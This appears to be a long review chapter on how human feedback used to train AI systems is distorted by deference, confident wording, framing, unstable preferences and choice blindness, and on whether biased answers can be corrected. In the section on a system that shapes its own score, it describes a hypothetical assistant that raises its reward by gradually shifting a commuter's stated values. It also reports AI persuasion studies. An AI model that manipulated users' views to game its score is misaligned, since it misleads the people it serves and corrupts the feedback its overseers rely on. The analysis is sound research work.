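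In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues used a task that closely resembles annotation. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups of people, beginning with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in the park. For each photograph, they had to pick the best description from a list of negative words, such as "deceitful" or "lazy", or stop. Half were told that the work came from a neuroscience research group, and half that it came from a social science group.

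In the first study, with 198 postgraduate students, the neuroscience group completed 22.8 trials on average and the social science group 18.1. A second study with 396 people also found a difference, but a third with 382 did not, so the effect of the label is uncertain. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by late 2020, when they ran the third study. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. They also expected trust in scientists to explain the effect, but the evidence for that in the first study fell short of the usual threshold.

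More strikingly, many people finished under either label. In the first study 78 of the 198 completed all 30 photographs, and in the second 269 of 396 did. In a separate pilot, members of the public had said they would be very unwilling to describe the family in such terms (1.6 on a seven-point scale). A developer who took the answers at face value would have a dataset in which hundreds of people call a family in a park lazy or cruel. Few of them can have believed it, and they answered that way because a researcher had asked for an answer and offered no better option.

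### What annotators think the company wants

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a researcher wants and supply it, which can happen without any pressure. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes an experiment in which people followed orders to give another person painful shocks and then explained why. In 31 of the 70 explanations, participants appealed to science, and one wrote of wanting "to avoid biasing the study". An annotator with the same attitude will try to work out which answer the company wants and will think of this as doing the job well.

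Companies often make it easy for annotators to guess which answers they want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI prepared the annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring, they compared applicants' judgments with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. They said openly that they wanted to align the model to their own preferences as researchers. In an earlier project, OpenAI gave annotators about 100 worked comparisons to learn from.

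An annotator who follows a guideline isn't necessarily biased, since she may have agreed to follow it. But it is a mistake to treat her labels as her own opinion or the public's, and high agreement among annotators makes this mistake easier to make. Suppose two annotators each match the company's view on 90% of pairs, and their lapses are independent. They will agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, even if neither shares the company's view on anything. They agree because they have learned the guideline, but their agreement could easily be mistaken for a consensus about which answers are good.

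### Answers that sound confident

A text can sound authoritative with no institution behind it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

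Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when an answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Authority bias is easy to test for here because the facts can be checked, and crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more than their content justified.

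Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may simply sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a rival model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

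All of those models are several generations old, and the "expert" checks came from people who knew the hypothesis. More recent evidence on confident wording is mixed. One comparison of a language model with paid human persuaders attributed part of the model's advantage to its use of words expressing strong conviction. A much larger study in 2026 found that AI systems were more persuasive than people even though they used fewer such words.

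### AI systems as the authority

That larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI persuader. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to a random member of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, talking to an elite competitive debater raised it by 8.3, and talking to an AI raised it by about 13. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

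The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, including practice against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

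It isn't clear that any of this is authority bias. The experiments compared different persuaders, not different labels on the same messages, so they can't show how much an AI's standing contributes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling people that a message came from an AI made it no less persuasive. A person who hears 37 arguments and changes her mind may just be responding to the arguments. But participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had made things up. They therefore gave the source more weight than its evidence warranted, whether or not its status was the reason.

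Studying what people do with their money doesn't avoid the problem. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A rating taken right after a conversation would therefore record an opinion that the person mostly won't hold by the following year.

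An assistant that asks about goals is not usually trying to persuade anyone, so its influence may be smaller than in these experiments. But it can influence people without arguing openly. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with help from a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An assistant that knows its user well might have more influence, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites conflicting results. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another found that personalisation had only a small effect.

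### A system that shapes its own score

If a developer scores an AI system on whether people get what they say they want, a system that can shift what they say can raise its score without serving them any better. A model may also learn to agree with whatever its user already thinks, but in that case the user influences the model.

Suppose an hour is worth £10 to the commuter, but her assistant assumes £16. Each week it recommends faster, more expensive routes and explains why they are worth the money, and her figure moves a tenth of the remaining way toward £16. After ten weeks the gap has shrunk from £6 to 6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about £2.09, and she says an hour is worth £13.91. A second assistant also starts at £16, but each week it moves its figure a tenth of the remaining way toward her £10. After ten weeks it assumes £12.09, and the gap is again £2.09. Any score based on how well the assistant's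 choices match the user's stated values will rate the two assistants equally, although only the second has learned anything about her.

If the developer trains on those scores, whichever behaviour closes the gap faster will earn more reward, so an assistant could learn to persuade users without anyone intending it. The developer could tell the two assistants apart by comparing their users' answers with those of similar people who had no assistant, or with what the same users said at the start. But people also learn from good advice. If the assistant had pointed out that the commuter always arrives exhausted when she takes the slow route, £13.91 might be a better statement of her values than £10 was.

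This loop is an inference from experiments on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train a system on the opinions it had changed, but they suggest that the practical effect may depend on how often people talk to AI systems. If someone uses an assistant every day, its influence hardly needs to last ten months to have an effect.

### When annotators have the authority to decide

So far, authority has meant influence over what people say. A separate question is whose judgment should settle how an AI system behaves, and the answer affects which kinds of deference are a problem. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to look at. They can provide evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they can have authority of their own, so that their verdict, like a vote, gives the developer a reason to act because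 of who they are.

| Role | Whom to choose | A question that fits | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Usually noise |
| Evidence about public views | A representative sample | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Part of the finding |
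| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A conflict to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

Real projects often mix these roles. InstructGPT's annotators were meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but their instructions asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without specifying whose idea of harm to use. In a project from the same year, Anthropic's annotators mostly interpreted such words for themselves. The company did not filter them by agreement, but it kept a channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted their independence. Coyne considers the worst confusion to be presenting annotators publicly as independent experts or representatives while overruling them in practice, because this makes the company appear less responsible than it is.

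The authority role is the hardest to fill. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority just from the job. A group might acquire some if it is a random and representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Few groups of annotators come close to being such a sample, because companies rely heavily on crowdworkers and representative samples are expensive.

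An annotator whose role is to extend the company's judgment is doing her job when she defers to it. If her role is to provide evidence, the same deference destroys much of that evidence's value. When 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy a guideline that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. And if annotators have the authority to decide, those who vote as they think their employer would like hand the decision back to the employer.

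## Whether a stable preference lies beneath the answers

Deference distorts an annotator's answer only if she already had a view of her own. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that she did. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people have settled preferences.

Economists usually assume that people have stable preferences and report them with error. Under that assumption, if you ask the commuter often enough what an hour is worth to her, her answers should average out to the same figure whichever sensible method you use.

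In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but must discover them through practice, feedback and real consequences. On his view, the commuter's first answers may be impulsive and depend on the method of asking. With experience, the answers should become stable, and different methods should converge on the same figure.

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever the question draws their attention to. If the commuter produces her figure this way, she may have no stable preference for her answers to converge on. Practice could still make her answers consistent, but the figure they settled on would depend on how the questioning began.

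| Account | Asking the same question again | Changing the method | Gaining experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, reported with error | Random variation around one answer | Same order of preference on average | Less random variation |
| Discovered | Early answers vary more than later ones | Systematic gaps at first | The gaps close |
| Constructed | Similar answers only if the same things are salient | Systematic gaps in a predictable direction | Answers may steady without agreeing across methods |

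A person can have a stable preference on one question and none on another. A commuter may know that she prefers trains to buses but have no idea how much a quieter street is worth to her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that preferences exist in layers, from passing wants and practical goals to long-term commitments and abstract values. Two conflicting answers may therefore come from different layers, each fairly stable.

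### Preference reversals

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students about pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many of the students took the safer bet when they had to choose, but often asked more for the riskier one when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

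Suppose a woman chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $3.80 and the riskier one at $5.50. An assistant would get her the safer bet if it learned from her choice, but the riskier one if it learned from her prices. She is also open to a money pump if she would buy at the prices she named. Starting with the riskier bet, she swaps it for the safer one, sells that for $3.80 and buys the riskier one back for $5.50. She then has the same bet she started with and $1.70 less.

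The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. People start from the $16 and don't adjust far enough for the two-in-three chance of losing. Choosing draws more attention to the odds.

In 1979, Plott and his fellow economist David Grether set out to discredit this work as a challenge to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including poor incentives and the chance that students distrusted psychologists, and designed experiments to rule most of them out. Paying people according to their answers made the inconsistency more common. Those who chose the safer bet priced the other one higher 56% of the time without incentives and 70% of the time with them. Grether and Plott conceded that the inconsistency remained.

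Random slips don't explain these reversals well. In the group with incentives, people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher 69 times, and chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher only 22 times. If people slipped equally often when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal should be about equally common.

A better objection was that Grether and Plott's method of getting honest prices works only for people who satisfy the independence axiom. Someone who violates it could appear to reverse her preferences without doing so. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a payment method without this weakness in their 1990 study and still found reversals. They attributed about two thirds of the reversals to people overpricing only the riskier bet, and only a tenth to circular preferences.

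Plott's account fits the evidence better when people can practise. Chu and Chu reported in 1990 that participants mostly stopped reversing their preferences after the experimenters had exploited them as a money pump a few times, and Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals faded over repeated auctions. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated markets drift towards the last market price. People may therefore become consistent by copying the price, without learning anything about what they want. Annotators rarely get either kind of practice, because they don't bear the consequences of the answers they pick.

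### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. For each of six products, the students said whether they would buy it at that price, then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a fine wine above an ordinary one.

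Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. If they are right, consistency is weak evidence that a preference existed before the question. If an assistant first asks the commuter whether she would pay £20 to save an hour, that figure could set the scale of her later answers even if they satisfy all four axioms of expected utility.

The evidence is weaker than the original figures imply, since each fifth of the sample contained only 11 students. Bergman and colleagues found the effect again in 2010, though it was weaker in people with higher cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects in 2012. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the original experiments, on how much people want to be paid to listen to an annoying noise, and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides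 found a moderate average effect on prices. Arbitrary numbers probably do shift people's valuations, but a developer shouldn't expect those valuations to triple.

### Answers without opinions

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds because they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers in one interview barely predicted their answers in the next. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which wouldn't happen if opinions were gradually changing. Converse concluded that where answers were least stable, a small group held firm views and everyone else answered more or less at random.

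Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same instability in people with real opinions. After he corrected for measurement error, the underlying attitudes looked much more stable. Low consistency can't settle this disagreement, because both explanations predict it. Questions about things that don't exist provide better evidence. When Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion.

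A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude in that it contains some information. It shows what a person cares about once the question has drawn her attention to it. (Whether such an answer deserves respect is a separate matter.)

### Ratings against rankings

Annotators giving feedback on AI answers can score each answer separately or pick the better of two, much as people can price options or choose between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers from a small language model. They converted the scores, which ran from 1 to 7, into rankings and compared these with the direct choices. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and in 59.4% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5.

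Each method had three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, equal), and a tie under one method against a preference under the other counted as disagreement. If each verdict were equally likely and the two methods were independent, they would disagree 67% of the time. People also disagree when the method stays the same. In a separate check on rankings, a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The change of method therefore can't account for all of the 58% disagreement.

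Some of the difference did seem systematic. Bansal and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to denser answers but favoured accuracy when comparing two side by side. They also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of several answers. Which system looked better depended on how people judged the results. When people ranked answers, the ranking-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people scored answers, the ranking-trained system won by 4 points and the score-trained system by 5.

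In newer work on images, people agreed more when they compared images directly than when they rated them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for comparisons derived from ratings, neither of which is high. Agreement also doesn't show that a method has found what people really prefer, since they may agree because the method draws their attention to the same thing.

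### Moral choices over two weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

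On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from the answer she gave most often. The rate was lowest where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and higher where the features conflicted more. Tossing a coin every time would produce a rate of only 34% to 38%, because one answer would come up more often than the other by chance. On the least stable comparisons, participants' average rate was more than half the rate expected from coin tossing.

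People who took longer over their answers were slightly less stable, so haste alone doesn't explain the instability. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed less as the gap between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but some people changed much more than others. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features over time. The choices alone can't show whether they had worked out what mattered to them, as Plott would predict, or had got tired and taken a shortcut.

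AI models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. The models for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training. The participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, and doctors who allocate real kidneys may be steadier.

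### Inconsistent scores in human feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two existing datasets and argue that many annotations don't reflect preferences at all. In the first, PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

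The researchers used a language model's embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers, to find items with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They counted scores that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

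The PRISM figures are shaky because a robustness check at the same similarity threshold has 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and an inconsistency rate of 54.9% instead of 19.9%, and the paper doesn't clearly explain the difference. Many of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent may also not be, since a person can reasonably give different scores to different replies. Of those pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies.

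The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same model's reply to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as misreading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled view. In one case of constructed preference, an annotator scored a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. She could have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

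The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This follows largely from their method, since they took the absence of any plausible preference as a sign of a non-attitude. They acknowledge that the classification is a matter of interpretation. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so their figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all annotations.

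In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the analysis uses seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of these pairs equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of the paired ratings for those three differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

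The averages for the three pairs help to separate noise from the effect of wording. Average ratings of the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have pushed people in one direction. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. That is what stable opinions reported with a lot of random error would look like. The third pair, about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, averaged 6.2 both times. Even the reactor pair isn't conclusive, because one prompt asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other for maximum power, and a reader might think the first more dangerous. (The small survey on rewording that came up under framing had 15 participants, so its 13% was two people.)

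According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers took each person's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and compared their spread with that of random sets of the same person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five people drawn from the more consistent half of the annotators.

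This measure doesn't test whether people repeat their answers. Li and colleagues built the dataset to run from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give different ratings to different prompts about privacy. Someone who rated them all equally harmful would look more consistent. The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so the filter also makes the panel stricter.

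The arithmetic is unclear too. An appendix lists 17 flipped verdicts when panels are drawn from the more consistent half and 11 when they are drawn from the less consistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, while the two counts together are 18.7%. There is also no comparison with removing half the annotators at random, which would flip some verdicts in a dataset with so many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

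They agree with the standard view that if an annotator prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be reasonable. Their objection applies when the annotator has no underlying preference, or when the answers vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as wording or order.

### Choices that people don't recognise

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice for an option you rejected. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and at the time they noticed only 13% of the switches. Wu (2026) tried this with AI feedback in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed a reply labeled as their selection and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person,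 the page showed the reply they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their switches. Wu used language models to sort the written explanations, then checked the results.

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the switch | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
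| Gave reasons that fit the switched reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% overstates how many people lost track of their choice. In 87 of the 200 cases, they either objected or described the reply they had picked. Only 42 explanations clearly defended the reply they had not picked. Participants may also have noticed the switch and said nothing, perhaps because they took it for a glitch. Wu reports that 40% showed some awareness of the switches, counting what they said in a questionnaire afterwards.

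Wu argues that silent detection makes no difference in practice, since annotation platforms record only labels. But in ordinary annotation, the platform records the label when the annotator clicks, and nobody switches it afterwards. An undetected switch doesn't mean the original label was wrong or the person would choose differently next time. To find that out, Wu would have had to ask people to choose again.

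Participants may also have forgotten which reply they picked because the two seemed about equally good. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Undetected switches cast doubt on the reasons people give afterwards. One participant picked a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the switched reply as specific and accurate, citing details that only the switched reply contained. A developer who trains on written explanations may be training on reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. Switches can also change preferences. Wu cites earlier studies in which people's later choices of faces followed the false feedback, and in which reversed answers on political questions shifted how people intended to vote. An assistant that wrongly tells a user "you said you prefer the cheaper route" might therefore get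 her to agree and even change her mind.

### AI judges and corrupted labels

Wu also tested whether language models would make steadier judges. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of replies and explained their choices. Wu then told them, without any pressure, that they had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models could reread their earlier answer, though, which the human participants couldn't do. When that answer contained the choice but no reasoning, four models accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time.

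Open disagreement changed models' choices far more often. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. Many of the 15 were small or already superseded by 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. The test also measures how judges respond when a user argues with them, which may not happen in an automated pipeline.

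In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on data with a share of the labels flipped at random. In a small model, the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected replies halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, compared with about 33% in a larger model. Yet the small model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong, and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

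This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. In the earlier example, A's reward was 1 higher than B's, so annotators chose A 73% of the time. If 30% of the labels flip, A wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 59% of the time, and the implied difference in reward falls to about 0.37. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and A still does, but errors in fitting the model can more easily reverse the smaller gap.

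When half of the labels were flipped, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies was no better than picking at random, although the model's scores kept rising as the number of replies grew. Its picks had to be no better than random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Flipping the 30% of pairs that a reward model trained on clean labels scored closest together did more damage than flipping the 30% it scored furthest apart. People are also least reliable on close pairs, but an unsure annotator gets about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed every one. None of the flip rates comes from the experiment with people, so a developer can't infer from the 91% how corrupted real labels are.

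### Where answers hold steady

People repeat their judgments most consistently when one option is clearly better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They mostly stuck to their "much better" verdicts, but their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing models. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that ratings and rankings conflicted most for answers that people saw as close in quality.

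On every account, people waver somewhat on close calls, so inconsistent answers alone don't show that people construct their preferences. The bets are stronger evidence, because changing the method shifted people's answers in a predictable direction, and paying them didn't stop the shift. Nobody has run an equally good test on AI feedback.

Contested questions of value are often close calls because the considerations conflict. In the hardest kidney comparisons, about one answer in five differed from the person's usual choice. A developer who asks someone only once cannot tell whether the answer is that person's usual one.

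## When a biased answer counts as a mistake

To correct a bias, a developer has to decide which answer is wrong, and a conflict between two answers doesn't settle that. A lung cancer patient might choose surgery when her doctor describes the treatments by how many people survive, and radiation when he describes them by how many die. Either answer could be the mistaken one. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) makes the same point about the mug prices, $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for choosers.

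### The argument for correcting people

Many behavioural economists would treat the patient's conflicting answers as a sign of error and try to work out what she would have chosen without it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. It rests on four claims:

1. The patient has an underlying preference between the treatments.
2. That preference is consistent with her other preferences and doesn't depend on how anyone describes the treatments.
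3. Her answers conflict because something interfered with her reasoning, such as limited attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
4. Someone else can recover the preference from her answers.

If this is true, a doctor or an AI system can overrule something the patient said and still give her what she wants. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this reasoning to defend nudges, which steer people by changing how their options are presented. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

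The evidence that people construct preferences while answering casts doubt on the claim that she has an underlying preference. Infante and colleagues also doubt that better reasoning would make her consistent. They start from a cafeteria that Thaler and Sunstein describe, where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. A customer called Joe takes cake when it is in front and fruit when that is in front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whatever is in front, and be as inconsistent as Joe, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

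The first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms requires a rational person to have complete preferences. If SuperReasoner must satisfy it, he has to settle the matter somehow, perhaps arbitrarily. But Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his arbitrary choice was Joe's real preference all along.

It is also unclear whether inconsistent choices involve a reasoning error. The standard test case is a pair of problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. People choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

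| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violates the independence axiom. Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12–100, so only the first 11 tickets should matter, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical.

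Prospect theory attributes the pattern to people giving more weight to the step from a 99% chance of a prize to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%. Someone purifying these people's preferences would remove that extra weight as an error. But people in these experiments have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly, so they haven't misjudged the odds, even though they choose as if they had. Infante and colleagues conclude that nobody has identified a mistake in the participants' reasoning, only a departure from expected utility theory.

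Savage himself first preferred Gambles 1 and 4. After laying out the tickets, he asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error. He was entitled to do so, but the axiom didn't determine which preference to give up, and he could also have satisfied it by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

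Recovering someone else's preference is harder still. In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting prospect theory to those answers, then setting the patient's loss aversion coefficient (λ) to 1 and replacing her probability weights with the real probabilities. In the standard gamble from the section on loss aversion, this method would correct a stated utility of 0.82 to 0.70 for someone with a λ of 2. The corrected utility is only as accurate as the model, and choices alone can't confirm the model because different combinations of values and biases can produce the same choices.

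Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledged that whether true preferences exist was controversial, and offered their method as the best available when a doctor has to decide from poor data. Infante and colleagues accept the method for that purpose and call it regularisation, which means adjusting data to fit a model. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes, but that doesn't reveal where the person really lives.

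Infante and colleagues' broader charge is that purifying preferences means assuming a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, separates their critique into three objections and questions each. The objections are that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) concede that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Other defenders usually answer that they can purify preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. Even if they can, they still need some reason to expect that removing the errors will leave a consistent preference.

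The two sides agree that some choices are mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff for the amount they use. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because everybody would rather pay less for the same thing. The patient's choice is harder to judge because each treatment is better in one respect.

### Four tests applied to one patient

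McNeil and colleagues' figures, this time including survival after one year, were these for every 100 patients:

| | Survive the treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

If a mistake means violating the axioms, the patient has made one somewhere, because she can't prefer each treatment to the other. But she would satisfy the axioms by choosing surgery under both descriptions or radiation under both. An AI system could make her consistent by picking a treatment for her at random, but that wouldn't really correct her mistake.

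A second test is whether she would stand by her answer after informed reflection. Her doctor could show her both sets of figures, point out the conflict and ask her to think again. If she settles on surgery and gives the same answer a week later, she has good grounds for calling her earlier choice of radiation a mistake. But she may stay torn, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did over the disease problem. The doctor also has to mention one set of figures first, and that order frames her reflection too.

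In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed relying only on choices that hold across frames. On their rule, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The patient chooses surgery under one description and radiation under the other, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The rule can still eliminate some options. If a second hospital offered the same operation but more of its patients died at every stage, she would never choose it while the first was available, however her doctor described the figures. A system following the rule would therefore discard the second hospital.

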